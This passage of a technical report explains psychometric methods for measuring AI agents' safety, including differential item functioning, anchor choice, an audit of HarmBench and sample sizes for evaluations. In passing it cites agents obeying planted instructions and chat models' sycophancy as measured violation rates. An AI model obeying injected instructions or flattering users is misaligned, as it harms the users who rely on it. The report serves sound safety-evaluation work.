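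*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) examined whole profiles by giving nine models seven psychological questionnaires in English and Chinese. The language changed the shape of the profiles, and the change differed between models. The profiles still helped identify models across languages, though less well than within one language. Questionnaire answers are only indirect evidence about violations.

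A new version of a model falls between the two cases, since it shares much of its training with the old version but is a different system. The API checks by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues can detect that a model has changed, but not whether the items still measure the same thing. Testing that requires old and new versions of several models. With only one pair, a tester can't tell whether an item has become easier for updated models in general or this particular model has improved on it.

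### Differential item functioning

When invariance fails on a single item, psychometricians call it differential item functioning (DIF). Testers look for it by comparing agents that have similar trait levels but come from different groups. The Mantel-Haenszel method sorts agents into bands by overall safety and compares the groups' results on the item within each band.

In this invented example, developers P and Q have 20 agents each. The entries show how many agents in each band behaved safely on two items.

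| | P, less safe band | P, safer band | Q, less safe band | Q, safer band | P overall | Q overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 2 of 5 | 12 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 4 of 5 | 70% | 50% |
| Item 2 | 1 of 5 | 9 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 4 of 5 | 50% | 50% |

On item 1, P's agents behave safely 20 percentage points more often overall. But within each band, the two developers' agents behave safely equally often, 40% of the time in the less safe band and 80% in the safer one. P does better overall only because more of its agents are in the safer band. Psychometricians call such a difference in the trait "impact", not DIF.

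On item 2, the developers have the same overall rate, but P's agents do worse in both bands. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio summarises the difference:

odds ratio = Σ(P safe × Q violations / N) / Σ(P violations × Q safe / N)

where the sums run over the bands and N is the number of agents in a band. For item 2:

- In the less safe band, the terms are 1 × 9/20 = 0.45 and 4 × 6/20 = 1.2.
- In the safer band, they are 9 × 1/20 = 0.45 and 6 × 4/20 = 1.2.
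- The odds ratio is (0.45 + 0.45)/(1.2 + 1.2) = 0.375.

So on item 2, the odds that P's agents behave safely are 0.375 times the odds for equally safe agents from Q. For item 1, the ratio is exactly 1. A tester who looked only at overall rates would have suspected the wrong item. But with 40 agents, an odds ratio as far from 1 as 0.375 would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

Because Mantel-Haenszel combines the bands into one number, it can miss an item that favours P's agents in one band and Q's in the other. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, recommend logistic regression for such cases because it can let the gap between groups change with the trait level. DIF shows that something other than the matched trait affects the responses, but they stress that this does not prove the item is unfair. Someone has to read the item to find out what else is affecting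 the responses.

### Why the choice of anchors matters

To match agents on safety, the tester needs some items that work the same way in both groups, called anchors. If the tester matches agents on their total score, every item acts as an anchor, including any biased ones.

Wallin and Huang use an example of five equally discriminating items to show what can go wrong. To apply it to agents, suppose that the agents of developers P and Q are equally safe on average, and that the first three items are fair. The other two are easier for Q's agents, by 0.6 and 0.8 log-odds units, perhaps because Q trained on similar scenarios. The last column of the table shows how much safer Q's agents appear. The bottom row is an additional calculation for a tester who assumes that the shifts cancel out.

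| Assumption | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Q's apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1–3 are fair (true) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Item 5 is fair | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| The shifts average zero | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.28 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.28 |

A tester who uses item 5 as the anchor will conclude that Q's agents are safer and that the three fair items are biased against them. All three rows predict the same responses, so collecting more data from these items would not reveal the mistake. The data show that items 1 and 5 behave differently relative to each other, but not which one is biased.

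When testers don't know which items are fair, they usually assume that most are. In this example, they could choose the scale on which the median shift is zero. This gives the correct answer because three of the five items are fair. If Q's training had included scenarios like three of the five, the same method would give the wrong answer. If it had included scenarios like all five, every item might shift by the same amount, and no DIF test could distinguish this from real safety. To tell the difference, a tester would need new scenarios that don't resemble Q's training data.

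Another common method, purification, removes the items that look biased, re-estimates the trait from the rest, and repeats. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) warns that the result can depend on the initial anchors and that the final set may still contain items with DIF. When Zhang, Patel and colleagues tried purification on ten languages, they had no usable anchors left.

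They instead chose as anchors the 40 prompts whose curves changed least between languages, then tested this method on simulated data in which they knew which prompts were biased. When half the prompts were biased, equally in both directions, only 4% of the anchors were biased. When half were biased and all in the same direction, 60% of the anchors were biased, which is worse than choosing prompts at random. This is a serious problem for comparisons between developers, because training on one kind of attack will probably shift many prompts in the developer's favour and few against it.

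### An audit of HarmBench

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a HarmBench score measures one tendency to refuse harmful requests, and whether it does so equally for models from different developers. The study used published results for 81 chat models from HELM Safety, a leaderboard run by Stanford researchers. The newest models dated from November 2025. HELM Safety includes three other sets of prompts that might measure refusal, but the models passed them 92–94% of the time, which left too little variation to analyse.

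The audit covered 398 HarmBench items. Of these, 199 are direct harmful requests, 99 place such a request in a longer context, and 100 ask for copyrighted text. Two language models judged each response, which counted as safe only if both gave it a perfect score.

They hid a fifth of the responses, fitted models to the rest and used those models to predict the hidden responses. They scored the predictions by log-loss, where lower is better. Log-loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the fitted model gave to the actual response.

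| Model | Held-out log-loss |
|---|---|
| One trait, 2PL | 0.470 |
| One trait, equal discriminations | 0.330 |
| One trait, with a floor for each item (best one-trait model) | 0.322 |
| Three traits, one for each type of item | 0.258 |
| Seven traits, one for each kind of harm | 0.255 |

A log-loss of 0.322 means the model gave the actual responses a typical probability of 72%, and 0.258 means 77%. The three-trait model did better in all five random splits. The one-trait 2PL did much worse than its special case with equal discriminations, which suggests that the fit was unstable with only 81 language models. But the three-trait model also did better than the one-trait model when both had equal discriminations (0.263 against 0.330), so the conclusion does not depend on that poor fit.

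Copyright accounts for much of the difference. The traits for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785, while copyright correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. The researchers suggest that whether a model reproduces protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training, not on whether it recognises a request as harmful. Without the copyright items, separating direct from contextual requests still improved predictions in every split, but only from 0.293 to 0.278.

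The researchers then looked for DIF between 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, which had similar average scores (0.866 and 0.889). They used Mantel-Haenszel with three bands. To set a cutoff, they simulated 5,000 datasets without DIF and recorded the largest odds ratio, in either direction, from each. They flagged an item only if its odds ratio was more extreme than 95% of these maximums. They repeated the comparison with logistic regression.

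| Models matched on | Flags by Mantel-Haenszel | Flags by logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 13 | 17 |
| A separate score for each type of item | 1 | 2 |
| A separate score for each kind of harm | 2 | 5 |

The fall from 13 flags to 1 has two possible explanations. One is that the overall score combined different traits. Suppose one model is safe on 90% of direct requests and 50% of copyright requests, and another is safe on 70% of each. If the test has equal numbers of the two request types, the models get the same total score. If the first pattern is typical of one developer and the second of another, direct requests will look biased in favour of the first developer and copyright requests will look biased against it. Matching models within each type of item removes the apparent bias, because the items were fair and the developers' models had different strengths.

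The other explanation is that the new matching scores hid real bias. The researchers calculated each model's copyright score from the same copyright items they were testing. As with biased anchors, if most of those items favoured one developer for a reason unrelated to refusal, that developer's copyright scores would also rise and no single item would stand out. Stewart and colleagues say their results fit the first explanation but can't rule out real differences between developers within each type of item. Matching models on a separate set of copyright requests would help settle the question.

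The fall is also less complete with a looser cutoff, which about 20 of the 398 items should exceed by chance. At that cutoff, Mantel-Haenszel flagged 94 items when matching on the overall score and 50 when matching within types. Some of the remaining flags may arise because models from the same developer resemble one another, which the simulations did not account for.

The first explanation would be a positive result for safety profiles. If items were grouped by cause instead of type, what looked like DIF under a single score would be a difference in profile shape between developers. A tester therefore has to decide in advance whether to match agents on overall safety, which treats differences in shape as DIF, or on safety for each cause, which allows them.

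The same audit shows that groups can differ widely in average score without any DIF. The 48 closed models averaged 0.776 and the 33 open models averaged 0.507, but the audit flagged no items after matching the models on safety. Neither this audit nor the multilingual study tested agents that use tools.

### Evidence from capability tests

Two larger studies looked for similar problems in capability tests. They show how common these problems are in those tests, but not how often safety items are biased.

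*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested about 100 models with fewer than 20 billion parameters on school maths problems (MGSM) in 11 languages and general exam questions (MMLU) in seven. It used as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages, then checked whether each remaining item was harder or easier than in English.

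| | MGSM | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Items flagged, average across languages | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range across languages | 34–63% | 21–69% |
| Average change in difficulty (log-odds) | 1.14 | 1.50 |

Across both benchmarks, flagged items had shifted enough to change a model's chance of success by about 38 percentage points if it would otherwise have had an even chance. These shifts are specific to particular items, because they remain after adjusting for each language's overall difficulty. Swahili had the most flagged items on MMLU and tied with Telugu for the most on MGSM.

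Discriminations were even less stable than difficulties. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between languages in how MGSM items ranked was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination in the 2PL. The researchers could not test individual discriminations for DIF because they found no set of items stable enough to serve as anchors. The evidence is therefore weak for equal units as well as for equal starting points, so one agent's score in English is not comparable with another's in Swahili, even if both took translations of the same test.

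An item's difficulty can also vary between developers' models. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) studied five capability benchmarks and models that many different people and organisations had published, all derived from Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral or Phi. They divided the publishers in half and used one half's models to find the items with the least DIF between families. They then scored the other half's models on only those items, keeping the same mix of topics and difficulty.

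The overall rankings hardly changed, with correlations of 0.900 to 0.948 between the full and reduced tests, but close comparisons were much less stable. On four of the five benchmarks, 30.9% to 47.1% of pairs of models from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other changed places. Random sets of items with the same size and mix reversed 11.4% to 25.2% of these pairs. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, the reduced test reversed no more pairs than a random one.

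No family gained consistently, so the results don't suggest that these benchmarks favour one developer's models in general. Still, the effects were not just noise, because items that favoured a family in one half of the data tended to favour it in the other. Part of the instability was unrelated to family, since close pairs within the same family also changed places more often than with random items. Adjusting for ability in another way reduced the excess over random sets from between 17 and 29 percentage points to between 8 and 23. The researchers also acknowledge that some apparent DIF may reflect abilities that neither adjustment captured.

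A safety test that compares two developers' agents may have the same weakness. If the agents' violation rates for planted instructions differ by one percentage point, choosing different but equally reasonable scenarios could easily reverse their ranking.

### Tests designed for people

Researchers often give language models personality questionnaires written for people, which assumes invariance between two very different groups. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. These models are old, but the study is a useful example of failure at the lowest level of invariance.

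The models often agreed both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted, whereas people who agree with one usually disagree with the other. On a five-point scale, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5 points higher on a trait when the statements described it than when they described its opposite. This difference was 0.6 points for GPT-4 and close to zero on average for about a million people. GPT-4's difference was within the normal human range, though larger than 89% of people's.

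The researchers asked each language model to answer a second questionnaire as 100 different characters. People's answers form five groups that match the five traits the questionnaire is meant to measure. None of the language models produced this pattern. When the researchers divided each trait into three narrower ones, as the questionnaire's designers intended, the statistical model fitted people's answers better (CFI rose from 0.79 to 0.90) and GPT-4's worse (CFI fell from 0.78 to 0.55). Because the structure did not fit the language models' answers at all, there was no point in testing for equal discriminations or difficulties.

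The usual reliability statistics did not reveal this. Llama 2's answers had a reliability of 0.94, which would normally be excellent, but the one-trait model fitted them very badly, with a CFI of 0.49. A language model that agrees with everything answers consistently for reasons unrelated to extraversion.

The experiment compared characters played by one model with real people, so it does not show how models differ from each other. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that two factor analyses published in 2025 also found groupings that did not match those in people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues argue that invariance can't be assumed between language models either, because developers train them to different degrees on different data. A human questionnaire therefore does not justify describing an agent as "more impulsive than most people", and testers need separate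 evidence before using it to compare agents.

### What to do when invariance fails

Full invariance across every developer, wording and language is unlikely, but some comparisons may still be possible.

If only a few items differ between groups, the tester can assume partial invariance, giving those items separate difficulties for each group and keeping the rest equal. *Measurement Invariance of Psychotic-Like Symptoms as Measured With the Prodromal Questionnaire* does this for discriminations, at each step freeing the one that most improves the fit. The remaining items act as anchors, and the comparison relies on the assumption that they are fair. The tester should choose anchors for each cause from several kinds of task and repeat the comparison with other plausible anchors. If the choice of anchors changes which developer scores higher, the data can't support a ranking.

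Deleting flagged items from a safety test can hide real improvements. Suppose Q has taught its agents to notice instructions hidden in attachments. Items with attachments will then show DIF in Q's favour because the agents have improved. If Q's agents have only memorised the test's attachments, the items will show the same DIF without any real improvement. The tester can distinguish the two cases by writing new items with different attachments. Zheng and Yang also warn that their low-DIF items are not a better measure of ability and that their results don't justify removing the others.

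**Approximate invariance.** Requiring exact equality may be too strict when many items differ slightly. Zhang, Patel and colleagues used priors that pulled all prompts' shifts towards zero. The pull was strong for the anchors, but did not force their shifts to equal zero, and the other prompts could have larger shifts if the data clearly supported them. Allowing for these shifts raised AUC on held-out responses from 0.888 to 0.940. But for developer families left out of the fitting, the full model (0.834) did worse than using each prompt's average safety rate in each language (0.863). Their simulations show that the method can fail when most shifts favour the same group, so it is better suited to comparing wordings than to comparing developers when one may have trained on the test.

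**Narrower claims.** When neither method works, a tester can still report what happened on a fixed set of scenarios. For example, the tester might report that in 40 specific scenarios, in English and with a particular scaffold, Q's agents obeyed planted instructions in 8% of episodes and P's in 15%. This claim doesn't require a shared trait scale, and it may be enough for a company whose own tasks closely resemble the scenarios. It doesn't show that Q's agents are more resistant to planted instructions in general. Comparing one developer's agents with each other requires less evidence than comparing agents from different developers, but the tester should still check that the items work the same way for old and new versions.

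## How many agents, scenarios and runs are needed

The amount of data a tester needs depends on the claim. Showing that one agent gives in to planted instructions more often than to harmful requests takes hundreds of episodes with that agent. Showing that these two tendencies are separate traits across agents in general takes dozens of agents, and running a few agents more often can't replace testing more agents.

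### Four sample sizes

A study of safety profiles has four sample sizes, and each reduces a different uncertainty.

| More of these | Reduce uncertainty about | But leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns | How often the agent breaks the rule in this exact scenario | Whether other scenarios would give the same rate |
| Scenarios per cause | The agent's rate for that cause in general | Whether the rate depends on the wording |
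| Prompt wordings | How the agent behaves when the phrasing changes | Whether other agents behave the same way |
| Agents | How rates vary and correlate from one agent to the next | Whether future agents will resemble these |

Suppose violation rates average 20% across agents, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and a tester wants to estimate that average. With N agents and n independent episodes for each, the variance of the estimate is

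variance = (variance between agents)/N + (variance between episodes)/(N × n)

| Agents | Episodes per agent | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 4.2 points |
| 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 3.2 points |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 2.1 points |

Running a hundred times as many episodes cuts the error by only a quarter, because it shrinks only the second term. Testing four times as many agents halves the error. Estimates of correlations, traits and classes have the same limitation, because each agent adds only one data point, however precisely it is measured.

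### Telling two violation rates apart

For a claim about one or two agents, the main question is how many episodes to run. To tell rates p₁ and p₂ apart, the number of independent episodes needed for each rate is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%. For rates of 5% and 10%, the bracket is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375. Dividing by 0.05² gives 55, and multiplying by 7.84 gives about 430 episodes per rate.

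| Rates to tell apart | Episodes per rate |
|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 59 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 20% and 25% | 1,090 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,310 |

With only 20 episodes per rate, a study has about a 9% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 5% and 10%, so finding no difference is very weak evidence that the rates are the same.

Pairing can reduce the number of tasks needed. If each task has one version for each cause and an agent's results on the two versions correlate at 0.5, about 225 tasks are enough to distinguish a 5% rate from a 10% rate.

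Making many comparisons requires more episodes. Twelve agents form 66 pairs, so at a 5% risk per pair a tester should expect about three false alarms if all the agents are equally safe. Keeping the risk of any false alarm across all 66 pairs at 5% means raising the critical value from 1.96 to 3.37, which increases the requirement from 430 episodes to about 975.

An agent may also commit no violations during testing. If its true violation rate per episode is p, the chance of n episodes without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n. Twenty episodes without a violation are therefore compatible with a rate as high as 14%, and a tester needs about 300 such episodes to rule out rates above 1%.

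### Reruns and near-copies count for less

These figures assume independent episodes. Ten runs of one scenario are not independent, because an agent that falls for a trick once will probably fall for it again. The standard correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of episodes from each scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0, a rerun is as informative as a new scenario, and if ρ is 1, every rerun repeats the first result. Dividing the total number of episodes by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent episodes that would be equally informative. As *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out, even a weak correlation can make the effective sample size much smaller. With 25 prompts from each template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts are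 only as informative as about 290 independent ones.

The same paper gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a 2023 chat model. The card reports that on four of 328 prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but dividing four by 1,640 to get 0.24% would be wrong because the four are prompts, not responses.

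The correction can be large. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of sycophancy in Gemini chat models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts, using each prompt with several models and under several conditions. Responses to the same prompt correlated at 0.171, so the effective sample size was about 1,716, and the published error margins should have been about 2.3 times as wide. The main effects kept their direction when the researchers accounted for this correlation.

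Items written from one template can be almost interchangeable. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests whether language models can recommend industrial maintenance, using about 45 questions built from each rule. Results on questions from the same rule correlated at about 0.90, which cut the effective sample size roughly 40-fold, to about 130. When it treated each rule as one observation, the paper found no significant difference within any of the four closest pairs of leading models. Safety scenarios that a language model generates from a few examples may have the same problem.

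Reruns can increase the effective sample size only up to a limit, which is the number of scenarios divided by ρ. If ρ is 0.5, distinguishing a 5% rate from a 10% rate requires at least 215 scenarios for each rate, however many times the tester runs them.

| Runs per scenario | Scenarios needed | Total episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 430 | 430 |
| 5 | 258 | 1,290 |
| 10 | 237 | 2,370 |
| Unlimited | 215 | Unlimited |

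Five runs per scenario can be sensible if scenarios are hard to write but easy to run. Increasing from five to ten runs per scenario reduces the number of scenarios needed by only 21 and nearly doubles the number of episodes.

Averaging out an agent's reaction to the wording requires more wordings, not more scenarios or reruns. Suppose each wording shifts each agent's violation rate by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 4 points. The standard deviation of the difference between two agents is then √2 × 4, or 5.7 points. Detecting a true difference of 5 points with 80% power takes (2.8 × 5.7/5)², or about 10 wordings, even with unlimited episodes in each.

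### A trade-off that disappeared

Claims about agents in general often rest on a correlation, such as a finding that agents that resist one cause tend to give in to another. *Safety, or Just Capability?* shows how misleading a correlation from a few models can be. It compared two safety tests on models released in 2024–25. One test measured how often a model recognised harmless records of agents' actions as harmless, and the other measured how little of a harmful task the model completed when acting as an agent. The rank correlation between the two was −0.64 with seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but +0.02 with 18 models.

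Fisher's method gives approximate 95% intervals for both figures. It converts a correlation r to artanh(r), which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. For −0.64, the converted value is −0.76, and the standard error with seven models is 1/√4 = 0.5. The interval is −0.76 ± 0.98, or −1.74 to 0.22, which converts back to correlations from −0.94 to +0.22.

| Models | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
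|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.64 | −0.94 to +0.22 |
| 18 | +0.02 | −0.45 to +0.48 |

The intervals overlap widely, so the two results don't contradict each other. The first interval included zero, and the second includes moderate correlations in both directions. The larger study therefore removed the evidence for a trade-off but didn't show that the two tests are unrelated.

The researchers also drew random sets of seven models from the 18. A quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value, close to the roughly 27% expected by chance if the true correlation were zero. When they left out one developer at a time, the correlation across the remaining models ranged from −0.22 to +0.39.

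The mistake came from which seven models the researchers tested, and more items or runs would not have prevented it. They split each test in half at random and compared the models' scores on the two halves. The estimated reliabilities were 0.99 for recognising harmless records and 0.96 for the harmful tasks. At these reliabilities, random measurement error multiplies a correlation by √(0.99 × 0.96), or 0.97, so perfect measurement of the same seven models would have changed the correlation only from −0.64 to about −0.66.

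The study of 18 models had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.62, and a lower chance of detecting weaker ones. By the same calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 requires about 29 independent agents, and a correlation of 0.3 requires about 85.

### When models come in families

The design effect also applies to related models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 134 models to look for several traits. If a study had that many models in families of ten, and scores within a family correlated at 0.5, the design effect would be 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The study would then estimate an average about as precisely as one with 24 independent models.

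The right within-family correlation to use is uncertain and probably depends on the behaviour. In *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, the developer accounted for about 1% of the variance in chat models' scores on one dimension. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, the developer accounted for roughly 34% of the variation in one safety measure and 57% in another, after adjusting for general knowledge. Using these shares as within-family correlations gives very different effective sample sizes.

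| Within-family correlation | Design effect | Independent models out of 134 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.09 | 123 |
| 0.34 | 4.06 | 33 |
| 0.50 | 5.50 | 24 |
| 0.57 | 6.13 | 22 |

The loss is smaller when a tester estimates a correlation between two causes. If the two causes are unrelated and each has a within-family correlation of 0.5, the correlation used in the design effect is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the 134 models give about as much information as 41 independent models.

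Adding more models from the same families barely helps. Doubling every family to 20 models would bring the total to 268, but the effective number of models for estimating an average would rise only from 24 to 25.5. One model from each of 24 unrelated developers would be about as informative as the original 134.

Testers can't always tell from names which models are related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a method that compares models' internal weights, and its results suggest that a leaked Mistral model was not independent of Meta's Llama 2 70B. Testers can't compare the weights of closed models, but they can compare the outputs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that the more two models differed on a measure inferred from their responses to ordinary prompts, the less their failures tended to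 coincide. The correlation was modest (−0.27) across pairs of 30 models, after allowing for an existing measure of lineage.

Standard significance tests can also produce too many false positives when a study has few models. One common method treats each model's responses as a cluster and calculates standard errors that allow for correlation within clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that language models express, cites advice to use about 50 clusters, because the method underestimates error with fewer. With 11 to 20 models, a test designed to have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. Using model families as clusters would account for the similarity of models within a family, but 134 models in families of ten would form only about 13 clusters.

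### What trait, group and class models need

Statistical models with a separate curve for each item need more agents than a comparison of average rates does. In the best case for the two-parameter model (2PL), the tester knows each agent's trait level exactly. If those levels follow a normal distribution, and an item has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty equal to the average level, then one response from each of N agents gives a standard error of about 2.6/√N for the item's discrimination. Adding more items doesn't reduce this error.

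The first four tests in this table are real. Stanford AIMS Lab lists the sizes of the three agent tests, and the HarmBench figures come from the audit by Stewart and colleagues. The last row is a human exam invented for comparison.

| Test | Agents, models or people | Items | Best-case standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (web tasks) | 14 | 812 | 0.70 |
| AgentDojo (planted instructions) | 28 | 949 | 0.50 |
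| HarmBench (harmful requests to chat models) | 81 | 398 | 0.29 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 134 | 500 | 0.23 |
| Human exam | 2,000 | 50 | 0.06 |

With 28 agents, the 95% interval for an item discrimination of 1 runs from about 0 to 2, so the tester can't tell a useless item from an excellent one. The real error would be larger, because the tester also has to estimate the agents' trait levels. Rerunning the same agents would help only if individual agents didn't respond to particular items in their own consistent ways. Some of the agents in these tests probably also share a model.

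The other kinds of model have different bottlenecks:

- **Several traits.** The tester has to show that two traits are distinct enough to report separately. If their true correlation is 0.7, showing that it is below 0.85, the rough limit from simulations of human exams, takes about 55 independent agents, even with perfectly measured scores.
- **Several groups.** Suppose an item is harder for one developer's agents by one log-odds unit, enough to lower a 50% chance of safe behaviour to 27%. In the best case described above, detecting this takes about 76 agents from each developer. With the 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models in the HarmBench audit, the difference would have to be about 2.3 units, enough to move a 50% chance to 9% or 91%. The audit tested 398 items at once, so it would need a still larger difference to flag one reliably.
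- **Classes.** The sample must include enough members of the smallest class. If that class contains a fifth of all agents, a tester needs about 75 independent agents for a 95% chance of including at least ten of its members. This is only a minimum, because the analysis still has to tell those ten apart from the rest.

Researchers have long used simulations to plan human tests, but the resulting guidance doesn't transfer well to agents. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that human datasets tend to have thousands of test-takers, whereas language-model studies have many more items and far fewer models. Many models are also closely related to one another, unlike most people who sit an exam.

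The distribution of trait levels also affects estimates of item discrimination. *Parameter Recovery with Marginal Maximum Likelihood and Markov Chain Monte Carlo Estimation* (2018) simulated human tests whose items allow partial credit. Both estimation methods underestimated discrimination when trait levels were skewed and overestimated it when they were evenly spread. On the shortest tests, which had five items, only sample size significantly affected the size of the errors in discrimination.

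Agents' trait levels may well be skewed, because many recent models score close to the maximum on safety tests. On HarmBench, Spagliardi and colleagues found 19 models with scores between 0.95 and 1. Such models also provide little information about items. A response from a model with a 2% chance of a violation gives about one-thirteenth as much information about an item's difficulty as a response from a model with a 50% chance.

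Jiang and colleagues designed their 18,000 simulation conditions for AI evaluation. They generated data from three common IRT models and compared four estimation methods: marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and a neural network. The first two could become too slow or demanding to run on large benchmarks, and the other two can be unreliable with few models. A tester with few agents and thousands of items therefore can't solve the problem just by choosing a different estimation method. The HarmBench audit's unstable one-trait 2PL model may be an example, since the researchers fitted it by variational inference.

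Some evidence is more encouraging. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* examined two simple statistics for 1,000 questions from a knowledge test: difficulty, measured by pass rate, and discrimination, or how well a question separates strong models from weak ones. The researchers repeatedly drew 72 models from a pool of 122 and compared the results with those from their original 72. Correlations averaged 0.99 for difficulty and 0.97 for discrimination. Leaving out one developer at a time changed the results even less. But the pool included the original models, which makes close agreement easier, and the paper acknowledges that stable estimates don't prove the models are independent. Estimates for items about rare violations would probably be less stable.

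Stewart and colleagues discuss the dependence between models by citing three open problems in using psychometrics on language-model benchmarks. The problems come from a list of eight in a 2026 article by Preston Botter, a co-author of the audit. Two concern whether a statistical model can recover the right item parameters when the language models share ancestry and some scores are rare. Accurate predictions of held-out responses don't show that it can, because those responses may come from the same models or their close relatives. The third concerns small groups of related models. Nobody has established how well testers can estimate separate item parameters, choose anchors or calculate error margins for these groups.

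The researchers therefore used simpler methods in the audit, though they say these have the same problems. They compared only developers with at least eight models, a minimum they describe as a practical choice rather than a validated sample size.

A tester can check a planned study by simulating it:

1. Choose plausible trait levels and item parameters, and make agents from the same family similar.
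2. Generate a response matrix with the planned numbers of agents, scenarios and runs.
3. Fit the intended statistical model, preferably with more than one estimation method.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and count how often the analysis reaches the right conclusion.
5. Repeat it with data in which the claimed effect is absent, to find the false-positive rate.

### Ways to enlarge the sample

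Few unrelated models exist, so testers may want to create more cases from the models they have. Each of the several ways to do this changes the population that the results describe.

**Checkpoints** are copies of a model that a developer saves during training. Researchers can use fifty checkpoints from one training run to study how that model changed and when a weakness appeared, but not how finished models differ. Suppose training steadily reduces both the violations caused by planted instructions and those caused by deadlines. The two rates will then correlate strongly across checkpoints, even if they are unrelated across finished models from different developers.

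**Fine-tuned variants** are models trained further from a shared starting point. *Independence Tests for Language Models* examined 21 public models with the same 7-billion-parameter Llama design and sorted them into six families, each descended from a separately trained model. If the correlation within families were 0.5, the 21 models would provide about as much information as nine independent ones. At 0.9, they would provide as much as between six and seven. Such variants help show how further training changes a profile. A tester can also fine-tune models to have a known weakness and check whether the test detects it, but any correlations between causes would then depend partly on which weaknesses the tester chose to create.

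**Personas** are characters that a prompt tells a model to play. A tester could easily produce thousands, but the results would describe how one model portrays different characters, and the prompts would determine much of the variation. If half the prompts ask for a cautious assistant and half for a reckless one, violations with different causes may rise and fall together across personas, and the tester will find a single trait that comes mostly from the prompts.

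Scaffolds are a more legitimate addition, because companies do use the same model in several scaffolds. Running 12 models in four scaffolds gives 48 agents. If agents with the same model correlate at 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8, so the 48 agents provide as much information as at most about 17 independent ones. The effective number may be lower because agents also share scaffolds. The study can show whether profiles stay stable across these four scaffolds, but four is a small sample for generalising to others.

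None of these methods can substitute for testing models from more developers. If the within-family correlation is 0.5, models from 12 developers can estimate an average no more precisely than 24 independent models would, however many variants the tester adds.

### The minimum design for each claim

This table gives approximate minimums. All rows except those for an upper limit, a discrimination and classes assume 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm. "Scenarios" means independent scenarios with one run each. If agents are related, testers should multiply the number of agents by the design effect. A study that meets only the minimum for its claim has a considerable chance of missing a real effect.

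| Claim | Independent agents | Scenarios and wordings | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| This agent's violation rate for one cause is below 1% | 1 | 300, with no violations | Calculated |
| This agent differs between two causes (5% and 10%) | 1 | 430 per cause, or 225 tasks that each have a version for both causes | Calculated; the second figure assumes a correlation of 0.5 |
| Two agents differ in shape (one has rates of 10% and 5%, the other 5% and 5%) | 2 | 730 for each agent and cause | Calculated |
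| Two agents differ by 5 points across wordings | 2 | 10 wordings, with many scenarios in each | Calculated; assumes that wordings shift each agent's rate by a standard deviation of 4 points |
| Weaknesses to two causes go together strongly (correlation of 0.62) | 18 | Enough for highly reliable scores | Published in *Safety, or Just Capability?* |
| Weaknesses to two causes go together weakly (correlation of 0.3) | 85 | Enough for highly reliable scores | Calculated |
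| Two causes reflect usefully separate traits (true correlation of 0.7) | 55 | At least 20 per cause | Agents calculated; scenarios and the 0.85 threshold from simulations of human exams by Sinharay and colleagues |
| An item's discrimination is 1, give or take a standard error of 0.25 | 111 | The item itself, plus enough others to measure the trait | Calculated best case |
| One item is harder for one developer's agents (by one log-odds unit) | 76 per developer | The item itself, plus enough fair items to match agents | Calculated best case |
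| Agents form three classes (the smallest containing a fifth of agents) | 75 | Two separate sets of tasks per cause, to check that the classes recur | Agents calculated, as a bare minimum; no published minimum for agents |

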